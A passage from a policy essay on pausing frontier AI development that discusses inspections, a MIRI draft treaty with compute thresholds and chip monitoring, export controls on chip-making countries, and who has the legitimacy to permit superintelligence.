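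Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. That is sensible, but a rival then has to take METR's word for the conclusions. A rival would find its own inspectors more convincing. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a factory in Utah and American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk. A company would be much more reluctant than those governments were to let a competitor's staff watch it train a model.

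Inspectors also need somebody to act on what they find. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparing evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks obey supervisors for fear of serious government penalties. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that expects its rival to pace gains 1 by racing. If it faced a penalty of 5, a 10% chance of being caught would lower its expected payoff by only 0.5, so it would still race. It would pace only if that chance were above 20%.

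The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant for governments that don't trust each other. The United States and China would join first and form an executive council, which could later add other members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

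Inspectors would mainly monitor chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones. Training runs of up to 10²² arithmetic operations would need no permission. Larger runs would need approval and monitoring, and runs would be banned from 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take roughly two to four years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat would have to hide many such groups and connect them.

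Governments would first have to find the chips that people already own. Under the proposal, they could use supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then need physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop reliable tamper-resistant monitors to build into them. The United States and China could each do their own checks, so neither would have to rely on an evaluator the other had chosen.

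Better algorithms would gradually make a limit based on computing power ineffective. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft therefore bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

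Enforcing that ban looks like the weakest part of the plan. Enforcement relies on an estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough that governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer people might report it.

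Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and might face sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could also "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. That wording could cover sabotage and perhaps military force. A government that doubted the danger might see it as a threat by two powerful countries to attack any competitor.

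### Whether a few states would be enough

A small group of governments could restrict the supply of new chips without a global vote. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. American companies design most of them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and Japanese companies provide essential materials and equipment. If these five governments agreed, a veto like Russia's in the autonomous weapons talks could not stop them.

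The chip-making countries could not stop China, which already has many advanced chips and makes some of its own. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Chinese developers have still produced the best open-weight models. Export controls can slow a rival, but they don't assure anyone that it has stopped. The smallest group that could halt frontier training for long is therefore probably the chip-making countries together with China.

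Nuclear export controls are a partial precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on limits to their exports, without waiting for the buyers' consent. Their controls made it harder to build a bomb, but Pakistan and North Korea still built one. The suppliers' group later grew to 48 governments that decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

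A group large enough to stop superintelligence may still be too small to have the right to permit it. Among the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work. Their conditions don't include the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China, so their governments could agree to let someone build superintelligence without asking their own citizens or those of any other country.
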